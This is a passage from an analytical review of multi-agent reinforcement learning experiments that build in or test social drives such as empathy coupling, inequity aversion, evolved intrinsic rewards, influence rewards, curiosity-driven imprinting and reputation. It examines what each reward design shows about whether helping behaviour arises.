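r = β(D_self,t − D_self,t+1) + 0.5 β(D_partner,t − D_partner,t+1) = r_self + 0.5 r_partner.

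The second term is half the reward the Partner would receive if it were the same kind of learner. Affective empathy in these experiments is therefore a coupling weight of w = 0.5, halfway between selfishness and team reward. The Possessor feeds the Partner because doing so earns points, and the experiment shows that the learning algorithm found a good policy for its reward.

A weight of 0.5 is also far above the threshold for cooperation in the simplest world. When a well-fed Possessor passes food to a hungry Partner, the Possessor has a 10% chance of spending one step at Low before it can eat again, while the Partner gets about nine steps at High, after discounting at γ = 0.99. A weight of about 0.01 should already make this worthwhile, so it would have been surprising if a competent learner had failed to share.

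The equivalence also predicts how generous the Possessor should be. A meal relieves more drive the hungrier its recipient is, because the drive is the square of energy. If we ignore the trip, a Possessor with w = 0.5 should hand over its food once the Partner is roughly twice as far below the set point as the Possessor is, and this favouritism towards itself comes entirely from the designer's choice of w.

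### Why a selfish Possessor lets the Partner starve

Selfish Possessors did not learn to share, even though the episode ends for both agents when the Partner starves. Yoshida and Man point out that EAT is always best for the Possessor's own energy, because passing food always carries a risk of dropping to Low. This does not explain why the Possessor doesn't keep the Partner alive to prolong its own episode. The answer given here is again derived from their reward formula, but they do not make this derivation themselves.

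The reward is a difference, so nearly everything cancels when it is added up. Without discounting, the total over an episode of T steps is

β[(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T)] = β(D₀ − D_T).

The total reward depends only on the first and last values of the drive. In the grid, a Possessor that starts and finishes at its set point earns zero in total, whether the episode lasts 300 steps or 3,000.

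With discounting, the terms no longer cancel completely. For an endless episode the total is β[D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)], so the agent does best by keeping its drive low at every step. If the episode instead stops at step T, the total is what the agent would have received if its drive had stayed at D_T forever. A Possessor that has just eaten until full therefore loses nothing when the episode ends, because its drive could not have gone any lower.

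For a coupled Possessor, the Partner's drive freezes too. If the Partner starves in the grid, its energy is −1 and its drive is 1, so the Possessor loses 0.5 × 100 × 1 = 50 points before discounting.

Whether perception alone fails to produce sharing thus depends on how the reward treats survival. If the designers had given the Possessor one point for every step it stayed alive, keeping the Partner fed would have let the Possessor collect points for longer, and a purely selfish agent would have had good reason to share. The cognitive condition might well have produced careful, well-timed feeding without any concern for the Partner in the reward.

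The field is a little different because even a selfish agent has some interest in keeping its partner alive. If the agent has an accident, it needs somebody to bring it food. But accidents are rare and the agents discount future rewards heavily. With γ = 0.99, an agent's own future accident has a total discounted weight of only about 0.05, and the partner would also have to be willing to help. More frequent accidents or a longer horizon might have led selfish agents to rescue each other.

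### Reading the Partner's state from its expression

In the experiments so far, the simulation gives the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level, which bypasses the symbol grounding problem described in the first section. Yoshida and Man removed part of this help in a further test. Each agent displays an "expression", a list of five numbers that a small neural network computes from the agent's energy. Both agents use the same network, and its random weights never change.

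The Possessor has access to both its own energy and its own expression, so it can then train a second network, the self-decoder, to estimate energy from expression. It applies this decoder to the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's energy. Squaring that estimate gives an estimate of the Partner's drive, which enters the reward at the same weight of 0.5.

This resembles Byrnes's proposal, in which a predictor learns from a person's own body and then responds to thoughts of someone else. It works here because both agents express the same state in the same way. If the Partner's hungry expression looked like the Possessor's well-fed one, the Possessor would misread it. Training would not reveal the mistake, because the Possessor checks the decoder only against its own energy. The designers still decide which expression belongs to the Partner and how the decoded value affects the reward.

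To find out how much the decoder contributed, Yoshida and Man repeated the grid experiment with an untrained decoder that kept its random starting weights. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs. In the cognitive and full conditions, the Possessor observed either the raw expression or the decoder's estimate.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
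|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoder's estimate | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoder's estimate | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

A Partner that starts at the set point and never eats survives for about 333 steps, because it loses 0.003 per step. The cognitive results are all close to this, so these Possessors probably barely fed the Partner.

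In the affective condition, the pair survived for 1,628 steps on average even with an untrained decoder, about five times as long as an unfed Partner would. This is surprising because an untrained decoder's estimate should be meaningless. With a trained decoder, the pair survived for 2,147 steps, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. In the full condition, training the decoder more than doubled survival, and that benefit looks real.

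Yoshida and Man had not expected this. They suggest it may be related to energy being continuous in the grid, since an untrained decoder did not have this effect in the food-sharing world, where energy has only two levels. Possibly, a random network of this type gives an output roughly proportional to the size of its input if its constant terms (biases) are zero or small. The decoded value would then grow as the Partner moves away from the set point in either direction, and its square would have about the right shape for a drive. Only the scale would be random, so the Possessor would in effect get a random coupling weight. This would also fit the very wide confidence intervals, which suggest that some runs lasted thousands of steps while others failed early.

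If this explanation is right, a drive to help may not need an accurate picture of another's feelings, only a signal that gets worse when the other is in need and better when it receives help. This supports the hypothesis, because such a signal would evolve more easily. But the same result weakens any inference from helping to understanding, because the Possessor with an untrained decoder often keeps the Partner alive without having learned anything about what the Partner's expressions mean.

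### A smaller replication with a scrambled signal

A natural check is to break the connection between the signal and the Partner's real state. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) did this in a much simpler system with no learning. The agent plans ahead using hand-written rules and scores each plan by its own predicted internal state. It shared food when the partner's distress fed into that state, but not when it could only observe the partner's energy. The helping stopped when Sanyal replaced the partner's energy with an incorrect value. This is compatible with the untrained-decoder result, because an untrained decoder still responds to the Partner's actual condition, unlike a scrambled signal.

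Sanyal's system also avoids the complication of a shared ending, because the partner's death does not end the agent's episode. In a one-step version of food sharing, the agent switches from eating to passing at a coupling strength of about 0.91. In a longer version, where it must carry food along a corridor, a strength of 0.25 is enough if energy needs are low. If they are medium or high, no strength up to 1 saves the partner within the time allowed, so an agent with a drive to help can still fail to help because its environment is too harsh.

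Sanyal argues that this coupling is more than a renamed social bonus, because the partner's distress changes the agent's own internal state and the score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. The distinction may matter for a theory of how brains work, but it makes little difference to the agent's incentives. The score includes the agent's "body-budget error", which Sanyal defines as the agent's own distress plus the coupling strength times the partner's. The partner's distress therefore lowers the score of any plan that leaves the partner hungry, just as an explicit welfare term would. Sanyal is equally clear that the negative result was inevitable, since with the coupling at zero, information about the partner could not affect the score and the agent was bound to ignore it.

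### Guilt, envy and the golden rule

Researchers were writing social motives into rewards well before this. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents a preferred balance between their own rewards and others' rewards, which psychologists call social value orientation. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had an agent imagine changing places with another, inspired by the golden rule.

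| Study | What the agent maximises | Baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | own reward − e × (average amount by which others are ahead) − g × (average amount by which it is ahead of others) | Selfish agents | With guilt (g), 2 of 5 agents consistently clean the river |
| McKee and colleagues | own reward − k × (gap between the preferred and actual balance) | Agents that prefer all the reward for themselves | Total return in HarvestPatch rises from 588 to 1,553 |
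| Bussmann and colleagues | c × own value + (1 − c) × value after changing places | Selfish agents; agents with a hand-written penalty | The most equal sharing occurs at c = 0.5 |

Hughes and colleagues used two gridworld games, Harvest and Cleanup. Harvest works like Commons Harvest in the previous section. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no reward. Agents in both games can also fine each other, which takes 1 point from the agent that imposes the fine and 50 from the agent that is fined.

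For two players, their formula translates directly into coupling weights. When an agent is ahead, it maximises (1 − g) × own + g × other, which puts a positive weight of g/(1 − g) on the other's reward relative to its own. When it is behind, it maximises (1 + e) × own − e × other, which gives a negative weight of −e/(1 + e). In their strongest results e was 5, so an agent that was behind valued each point lost by the other at about 0.83 of a point gained for itself. The weight on guilt was much smaller, at 0.05, but the comparison uses running totals of past rewards, so the same apple keeps adding to an agent's guilt until it fades from the total.

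Guilt worked best in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. A single envious agent among five could keep the apples growing, because it fined anyone who took too many. This is probably the clearest example in these studies of why it is risky to infer motives from cooperation. The group harvested sustainably, as a caring group might, but its only social motive was one agent's dislike of seeing others do better. The fines also destroyed much of what the group gained.

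Hughes and colleagues say they did not use team reward as a baseline because it builds in the altruism they wanted to see emerge in individuals, and because it is known to be hard to learn from. The first reason applies in part to their own method, since guilt also puts others' rewards into the individual's reward. The second suggests a simpler explanation of their results, that guilt and envy may have helped largely by giving agents prompt feedback about harm that would otherwise have shown up much later. Consistent with this, the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal.

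They also ran a test that made reciprocity impossible. Two agents sat in separate rooms, and one could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other. Selfish agents never pressed it, while guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, even though doing so could only reduce the number of apples they ate. Foresight therefore can't explain the sharing, but the designers had written guilt into the agents' reward.

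Each agent in the study by McKee and colleagues has a target angle that represents how it prefers reward to be split between itself and others. At 0° an agent prefers all the reward for itself, at 45° it prefers that others earn as much as it does on average, and at 90° it prefers all the reward for others. The agents played in groups of five drawn from populations of 30. In HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest, populations at 0°, 45° and 90° earned total returns of about 588, 666 and 1,553. In Cleanup they earned −10, 1 and 564. One likely reason the 45° agents earned so little in Cleanup is that the angle depends only on proportions, so they have no social reason to prefer high equal rewards to low equal ones.

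The altruists' high totals were unevenly distributed. On an equality scale where 1 means that everyone earns the same, altruists in HarvestPatch scored 0.29 and the 0° agents scored 0.90. Every altruist wanted others to have the apples, but some agents had to eat them, and only a few ended up doing so. Mixed populations that averaged 75° did much better in Cleanup, with a total of 1,939 and an equality score of 0.87.

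Two details of the design favour the altruists. McKee and colleagues chose the strength of the social term, k, by testing which value worked best for altruistic populations. Taken literally, the formula also makes the 0° agents worse than ordinary selfish agents, which would have no social term, because it deducts points whenever others earn anything.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, note that most versions of social value orientation reduce to a weighted sum of an agent's own reward and others' rewards. They added a preference for equal rewards and report that, in Cleanup and Harvest, their agents earned more in total and more equally than either selfish or inequity-averse agents. The agents seemed to contribute because of altruism and take turns because of fairness.

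The agents in these studies all receive the others' actual rewards. Bussmann and colleagues instead made the agent estimate the other's welfare by constructing an imaginary state in which the two have swapped positions and looking up how good that state would be for itself. In one of their gridworlds, a robot shares a room with a cat, and either can injure the other in a collision. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often, but they also survived less well and learned more slowly, because an injured cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger to the robot. The cat moves at random and cannot return a favour, so foresight doesn't explain the robot's restraint.

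In their other gridworld, a robot and a human collect batteries, each worth less the more one already has. Sharing was most equal when the robot gave the human's value the same weight as its own, which corresponds roughly to w = 1. When it gave the human's value three times as much weight, it collected fewer batteries than the human did. Both results are what one would expect from the formula. The swapping of places relied on code that Bussmann and colleagues wrote by hand, and the robot could do it even when the cat was out of sight. *EMOTE* (2023) continued this line of work with agents that infer another agent's rewards from its behaviour and maximise a weighted sum of those rewards and their own.

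### Concern without access to others' rewards

The most recent work combines these social motives with something like the self-decoder. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent can observe what others see and do, but not their rewards. The agent learns a model of its own reward, applies it to another agent's situation, and uses the resulting estimate in a standard social motive such as inequity aversion. For example, an agent that gets 1 point for eating an apple estimates that another agent also gets 1 point for eating one.

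They tested this in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Escape Room, where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave. In all three games, the best version beat selfish agents on both total return and a measure that falls when any agent does badly. In Escape Room and Clean Up, it matched agents that could see the true rewards. With inequity aversion in Clean Up, it outperformed them, and the worst-off agent earned more than twice as much. True rewards gave the highest total only in Commons Harvest, where almost all the extra went to one agent.

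This makes the earlier results more relevant to biology, since animals cannot read each other's rewards either. It also fits the evidence from the untrained decoder that a social motive can work without exact knowledge of another's welfare. But in the main experiments every agent receives the same reward for the same event, just as the agents in Yoshida and Man's study all have the same expressions. When rewards differ, the method estimates what the observer would feel in the other's place, which could be a poor guide to what the other needs. Similarly, a host who loves spicy food may serve it to guests who dislike it.

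Mohamed and colleagues also found that the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing, because some agent has to pull the lever or clean the river. To address this, they had each agent keep a ledger across episodes that gives less weight to its gains when it has been ahead. In Escape Room, agents with the ledger took turns pulling the lever. The designers again supplied the rule that produces this behavior, though people may see the turn-taking as a sign of a sense of fairness.

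### What the designs can still tell us

The hypothesis allows for innate social drives, so a simulation that builds one in tests the right sort of agent and is not necessarily circular. But the drive in these experiments is very close to the behaviour being measured. In the food-sharing world, a single PASS relieves the Partner's hunger and earns the reward. In the grid, the Possessor must pick up the food, move four cells and then pass it on, and only the last of these six actions relieves the Partner. The Possessor learned the route, but the goal of feeding the Partner was in the reward from the start.

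The experiments are more informative about which forms of concern are sufficient. It wasn't obvious in advance that envy would protect a shared resource better than guilt, that a population of pure altruists would be so unequal, or that a rough estimate of another's welfare could work as well as the true value. Results like these could help narrow down a short list of proposed human drives, because a drive that fails to produce sharing even in a five-cell world, with a competent learner and plenty of practice, is a poor candidate for the origin of kindness.

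In the cognitive condition, self-regarding agents that could perceive their partner's need did not learn to share. This counts against the idea that an agent will start to care about others as soon as it notices how they are doing. It is a weaker test of Millidge's argument for empathy by default, which depends on the brain representing "I am hungry" and "he is hungry" in similar ways. Yoshida and Man's network receives the two energy levels as separate inputs with separate weights, and nothing encourages it to treat them alike. A learner that used the same features to represent its own hunger and its partner's might begin by confusing the two, but these experiments do not show how long the confusion would last.

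## Experiments that do not reward another agent's welfare

In the previous section, designers wrote some form of concern for others into the agents' rewards, so it is not surprising that the agents shared. The experiments below don't do this. Some let simulated evolution choose the reward, some reward influence or curiosity, and some give agents only their own payoffs in a world where reciprocity would benefit them. Helpful behaviour here would be better evidence for the compact value generator hypothesis. In several cases, however, the designers still built in concern for others somewhere other than the agents' rewards.

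### Evolving the reward

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used natural selection to decide how far each agent's reward should depend on other agents' rewards. Groups of five agents played Cleanup and Harvest, the two gridworld games described in the previous section. An agent's total reward was its reward from the game plus an intrinsic reward u, which a very small neural network computed:

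u(f) = vᵀσ(Wᵀf + b)

Here f is a list of the five players' recent rewards, which fade by 2.5% per step, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has two hidden units, so W contains 10 numbers, b contains 2 and v contains 2. These 14 numbers are the part of the agent that evolves. Depending on their values, another player's apple can add to an agent's reward, subtract from it or make no difference.

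Each agent learns a policy by reinforcement learning while its 14 numbers stay fixed. On a slower time scale, selection copies the numbers from successful agents to unsuccessful ones and adds small random changes. Success means apples collected minus fines, without the intrinsic reward, so enjoying others' apples does not in itself make an agent's numbers more likely to be copied.

Evolutionary theory predicts that selection will not produce altruism if partners meet at random. The Prisoner's Dilemma from the theory section, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, shows why. Suppose a fraction x of the population has a generous reward and always cooperates, while everyone else always defects. Generous agents earn 3x on average and selfish agents earn 4x + (1 − x), or 3x + 1. Selfish agents earn 1 point more whatever x is, so generosity dies out, even though a wholly generous population would earn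 three times as much as a wholly selfish one.

If an agent meets its own type with probability q and a random member of the population otherwise, the generous agents' advantage becomes 3q − 1, which is positive when q is above 1/3. This is Hamilton's rule again, with q in place of relatedness.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways around the problem. In the first, they ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped agents of similar rank together. In the second, they kept the reward networks in a separate population from the policies. All five players in an episode received the same reward network, so a generous network never competed with a selfish one inside the same group. They selected reward networks by the group's total score and policies by their own player's score.

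| Partners | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | One per agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Similar rank | None | Same as the first row |
| Similar rank | One per agent | Very high scores |
| Random | Shared by the group | As good as similar-rank partners, or as hand-written inequity aversion |

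The baseline in the third row shows that grouping cooperators together was not enough. The agents also needed a reward that could respond to what happened to the others. In Cleanup, the best shared networks evolved into something close to a positive coupling weight, so agents found other agents' rewards rewarding. The Harvest networks were more complicated, with two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents there also had to stop others from taking too many apples.

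The designers built this concern for others into the selection process, although nobody wrote it into the reward by hand. They measured cooperativeness in Cleanup by how often an agent cleaned the river, and they judged shared networks by the group's total reward, which is a team reward applied to evolution instead of learning. When selection favours whatever raises that total, and the network can see everyone's rewards, we should more or less expect it to put a positive weight on the rewards of others.

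The experiment is therefore better evidence about where social drives come from than about what they develop into. Agents with the same learning algorithm, the same games and the same 14 adjustable numbers became selfish or cooperative depending on which agents they played with and how selection scored them. If human evolution was similar, explaining our social drives will require facts about ancestral groups, such as how often people dealt with relatives. An engineer could program the drive directly, without this history. Unlike biological evolution, the simulation also copied learned policies along with the inherited settings. A new agent started with its predecessor's skills, so it did not have to develop social behaviour from its drives alone, as a child does.

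Selection without such an arrangement can favour quite different behaviour. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes work at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which agents in gridworlds received no reward signal. They changed only through mutation, and those that gathered enough food and water reproduced. The agents evolved to make long foraging trips and to attack rivals for the resources in a cell. Both behaviours depended on what the agents could sense. John does not mention helping, which doesn't mean that it can't evolve in such a world, but the attacks show that selection for survival alone can favour aggression.

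### Rewarding influence

Cannell expects empowerment to explain most human drives except altruism. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested a social form of empowerment that could make this exception seem less necessary. Agents received a reward for affecting what other agents did, whether or not the effect benefited those other agents.

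Agent k's reward is αe + βc, where e is its reward from the game and c is its influence. For each other agent j,

c = D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

and k's total influence is the sum over all the others. The first distribution is what j is likely to do, given its situation s_j and k's actual action. The second is what j would be likely to do on average over the actions k might have taken. D_KL measures how different the two are. Suppose j goes left with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stays still, and k does each half the time. Averaged over k's actions, j goes left half the time. When k moves, its influence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If j ignores k, the influence is zero.

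The table gives the groups' final total scores. In the basic version, the influence calculation directly uses other agents' policies. In the second version, agents gain influence by sending messages. In the third, each agent learns its own model of what others will do.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, from Hughes and colleagues | 275 | 750 |
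| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat the selfish baseline, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. Jaques and colleagues also ran baselines with the same extra information or the same extra network parts but no influence reward. These sometimes did better than the plain selfish agents but still fell short of the influence agents, so the reward itself seems to matter.

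One run of Cleanup shows how influence can be useful to others. A single agent with the influence reward moved only to collect apples. Agents that could see it but not the apples could therefore learn from its movements whether any had grown.

A smaller test comes closer to measuring whether one agent will help another. One agent is shut in a box, and another can either let it out or keep eating apples. The selfish baseline opened the box in 0% of episodes, and the agent with the influence reward opened it in 88%. The apples never run out, so the rescuer has no obvious material reason to free the captive, and the designers did not include the captive's welfare in the rescuer's reward.

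It would still be a mistake to call this care. The influence reward jumps when the box opens because the captive's behaviour changes. If the captive benefited from the open box but behaved the same way, its rescuer would get no influence reward. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways. For example, agents in both games can fine each other, and an agent can strongly influence others by making them flee.

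Messages are safer in this respect. The listener learns only from its own game reward and can ignore any message, so a speaker gains lasting influence mainly by being useful. Consistent with this, agents that were more open to influence through messages tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But a speaker that will never meet its listener again loses nothing by misleading it. Selfish cooperation with tit-for-tat has the same weakness.

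Jaques and colleagues also trained agents whose rewards included everyone else's rewards, multiplied by a weight. The best weight was 0.85 in both games. It raised the group's total reward, but the agents benefited very unequally. In Cleanup, the researchers found no solution in which the group earned more than 20 points and every agent finished above zero. A high group total can also be misleading when one agent fails to learn. In Harvest, the group did very well if one agent never learned to pick apples, because the others had less competition, and the researchers had to discard those runs.

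### Giving another agent more choices

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper to increase the options of another agent, the leader, without any information about the leader's goals. Most goals are easier to reach with more options, so the helper should be useful to many leaders.

They measured the leader's choice in three ways:

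- discrete choice, the number of different states the leader can reach in n steps
- entropic choice, H(Sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ), which also takes account of how likely the leader is to reach each state
- immediate choice, H(π(a | sₜ)), the uncertainty in the leader's next action.

H is entropy, measured here in bits. A leader equally likely to move in any of four directions has an immediate choice of 2 bits, and one that will certainly go north has 0. The helper maximises the sum of γᵗC(sₜ), where C is any of these measures. Entropic choice is closely related to empowerment. The main difference is that empowerment considers the best possible way of choosing actions, while entropic choice uses the leader's actual policy and so can be estimated from observation.

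In the first gridworld, the leader can reach an apple only if the helper stands on a switch that holds a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead. In the second, the door is always open and the apple lies in a dead end, so the helper only has to stay out of the way. A far-sighted helper did, but some helpers with a short look-ahead stood in the entrance and kept the leader from the apple, because the leader would have few options in a dead end. A baseline helper rewarded for the leader's success always succeeded in both worlds.

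The method also worked in harder settings. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader had 55.3% of the maximum immediate choice and 94.3% of the maximum reward. With a random partner, it had 19.1% and 4.0%, so choice was a reasonable stand-in for reward. Helpers trained on choice did about as well as helpers that shared the leader's reward, and much better than random ones. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, and protected it better than helpers trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because choice changes at every step, while the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it, which would make choice easier to learn from.

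This design spares designers from specifying the other agent's goals, which they usually have to do, but they still specify whose choices count toward the reward. If they had based the same reward on a pursuer's choices, the helpers would presumably have cleared that pursuer's path to the leader. The helper also has almost no interests of its own. In the foraging game, it gets nothing from the apples, so it never gives up food by helping, whereas the Possessor in the food-sharing experiments had to weigh its partner's hunger against its own.

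Immediate choice is high when the leader is undecided and low when it has one clear goal, so a helper that followed the formula strictly could score well by keeping the leader undecided between several apples. The helper did not seem to do this, perhaps because the leader's policy was already fixed and a leader between several apples was usually close to getting one.

### Curiosity and early companions

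The simplest reward in this group of experiments is curiosity, which has no social content. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) gave artificial fish only this reward and raised them in conditions modelled on an experiment with real zebrafish. In that experiment, researchers raised newly hatched fish for several months with companions of one of two colour types. When the fish could then choose between two groups, they preferred the familiar type, whatever their own colour.

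Each artificial fish saw the world through a forward-facing camera with 64 × 64 pixels. A neural network with two image-processing layers turned the picture into an action, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained it. The reward came from a second set of networks that predicted what the fish would see next:

reward = size of (predicted view − actual view)

The networks compare compressed versions of the two views, which preserve more information about things the fish can affect by moving. A blank wall soon gives almost no reward because it is easy to predict, while another fish that keeps turning gives more.

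McGraw and colleagues raised four orange fish together in a plain white cup and four blue fish in another, for a million steps each. They then turned learning off and placed each fish between an orange group and a blue group 1,000 times. The fish spent 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Five of the eight spent over 90% of their time there, and the other three spent 55% to 63%. When all eight shared a tank, they separated by colour.

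Curiosity probably produced a preference for the familiar because the fish had stopped learning, even though fish of a new colour ought to be more surprising. In the cup, the other fish were the only interesting things to look at, so each fish learned to approach things of that colour and kept the habit afterwards. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) makes the same point about imprinting, the early attachment that the goslings in the first section show. It reports that agents driven by curiosity imprint only if their learning has a limited window. If learning stays on, they keep looking for unpredictable experiences. The innate part therefore includes a schedule for learning as well as curiosity, as does Byrnes's account of the gosling.

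In *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning*, Lee, Wood and Wood conclude from similar experiments that general learning and curiosity are sufficient for imprinting. This challenges the idea that a gosling needs a crude innate detector for mother-like objects. However, the agents may have managed without a detector because their bare white enclosure contained nothing else worth approaching, whereas a real gosling hatches among moving grass, water and other animals.

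In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), researchers raised newborn chicks and machines in matching visual environments. Only some of the machines imprinted, unlike the chicks. The researchers infer that chicks' learning mechanisms steer them towards useful outcomes in a way that the machines' do not. An innate detector could do this, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

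A fish that stays near its companions does nothing for them, so grouping is not care. If anything, the separation by colour looks more like favouritism towards one's own group. Even so, these experiments have an advantage over most of the cooperation studies because they compare the agents with animals raised in similar conditions. A design can therefore fail by producing behaviour that real chicks or fish don't show.

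The newest work in this style goes further, although it isn't about social behaviour. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulated fruit fly body using 20 different intrinsic rewards, including forms of curiosity. They compared the agents with real flies' behaviour and with whole-brain recordings, which reveal some exploratory decisions more than 10 seconds in advance. The internal activity of agents trained with one of these rewards closely followed a rule by which the two halves of the fly's brain encode upcoming movement. Testing 20 candidate social drives against data from rats or children in the same way would be far more informative than showing that one of them leads to sharing.

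### Gifts that nobody sees

People often help strangers anonymously. For example, Plains Indigenous nations in North America left surplus food, medicine and tools at effigies called Manitokan for whoever came past next. Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a gridworld around this practice. It has four quarters, each with its own type of berry, and trees in the middle where agents can leave berries for others. At the end of an episode, an agent's reward grows exponentially with the number of different types it has, minus a small penalty for each step. All the agents could gain from leaving spare berries at the trees.

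The agents did not learn to trade. In tests with four agents, 7,000 episodes and 10 repetitions, they dropped some berries early in training, but the drop rate then fell almost to zero. The cause may be poor exploration rather than selfishness, since the agents mostly stayed in their own quarter even though exploring could have raised their own rewards. If they couldn't learn to fetch a second type of berry for themselves, their failure to trade is weak evidence about whether reciprocity needs an innate social drive.

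*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) isolated the difficulty in a simpler task. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. Once an agent has opened its door, it has no reason to keep the key, so a selfish agent and a generous one should both drop it for the other to use. Dropping the key is a hidden gift because an agent that finds it cannot tell whether another agent left it there.

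Every algorithm Malenfant and Richards tried earned less of the shared reward than an agent acting at random. Several learned to drop the key less often than chance. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. But when each agent also received a record of its own last action, the simplest type of learner succeeded much more often than chance, while the more sophisticated ones still failed. Without the record, an agent had no good way to connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. Malenfant and Richards then derived a correction to the learning rule that accounts for how the shared reward depends on a changing policy. The version that used only the agent's own policy gave the steadiest cooperation.

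The rewards were the same in the failures and the first success. Adding one input made selfish-looking agents look cooperative, so a cooperation rate can reflect memory as much as motive. A random agent is also a useful baseline, because without it the low scores might have been mistaken for partial cooperation.

### Reputation among strangers

Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because others will then be more willing to help you. It plays a role in human life and requires no concern for the person helped. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with 500 agents that learned only from their own payoffs. At each step, random pairs played one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent could see whether its own reputation and its partner's were good or bad, and a central rule updated the reputations after every round.

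| Rule | Who gets a good reputation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Agents that cooperate with good partners or defect against bad ones | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Everyone except agents that defect against good partners | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Agents that cooperate with anyone | Defection |
| Shunning | Agents that cooperate with good partners | Defection |

The two successful rules let an agent refuse to help a bad partner without losing its good reputation. Under the other two, an agent that punishes a defector gets a bad reputation, so it has less reason to treat good and bad partners differently.

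The payoffs from the theory section show how reputation can make cooperation worthwhile. An agent loses 1 point by cooperating. If it defects against a good partner, it carries a bad reputation into the next round, where it loses 3 points if it meets a discriminating agent, one that cooperates only with good partners. If d is the share of discriminating agents, keeping a good reputation is worthwhile when 3γd ≥ 1, or γd ≥ 1/3. If everyone discriminates, the threshold is γ ≥ 1/3, the same as against tit-for-tat. If γ is 0.9, at least about 37% of the population must discriminate for a good reputation to be worth keeping.

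Chiva Gil found a tipping point of this kind. Discrimination and defection competed at first, but once enough agents discriminated, the population quickly moved to cooperation. Reaching the tipping point took fewer discriminating agents under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing. Details of the learning algorithm also mattered, with some variants cooperating much more than others under the same rule and payoffs. These differences may explain why earlier studies of reputation among learning agents reached more pessimistic conclusions.

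These agents have a coupling weight of zero, and they should defect as soon as their reputation stops mattering. They fit Cannell's account of status-seeking, in which a good reputation is only a means to other ends. The experiment does not settle whether Cannell or Byrnes is right about humans, but it shows that a population can look considerate without an innate wish for approval, provided someone supplies a suitable rule for judging behaviour.

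### Which of the four claims the designs test

The evolved rewards are the most relevant result on how compact a drive can be, because 14 numbers were enough to produce cooperation in either game. But those numbers were applied to a supplied list of everyone's rewards, so the count doesn't include what it would take to solve the symbol grounding problem. Selection also produced different networks for the two games, and a drive that had to work across a whole human life would probably need to be more complicated than either.

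The animal comparisons can help identify the drives involved by ruling out candidates that produce the wrong behaviour. So far they cover exploration and attachment, and how much of human care grows out of attachment is an open question. The curiosity results matter more than they seem to if much of it does, but less if care depends mainly on a separate response to others' feelings, as Byrnes and Cannell both believe.

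The other designs are relevant to how agents acquire values, but mostly because they show how the evidence can be misread. Agents opened a box because this gave them influence, and cooperated with strangers because this protected their reputations. Helpful behaviour can develop in both ways without caring values, so later experiments need to rule out these simpler explanations. The failures are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seem, because in the key task the agents already had enough reason to cooperate and lacked only the information to learn how. Something similar may be true of the agents that hoarded berries.

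## Language models fine-tuned on cooperation games

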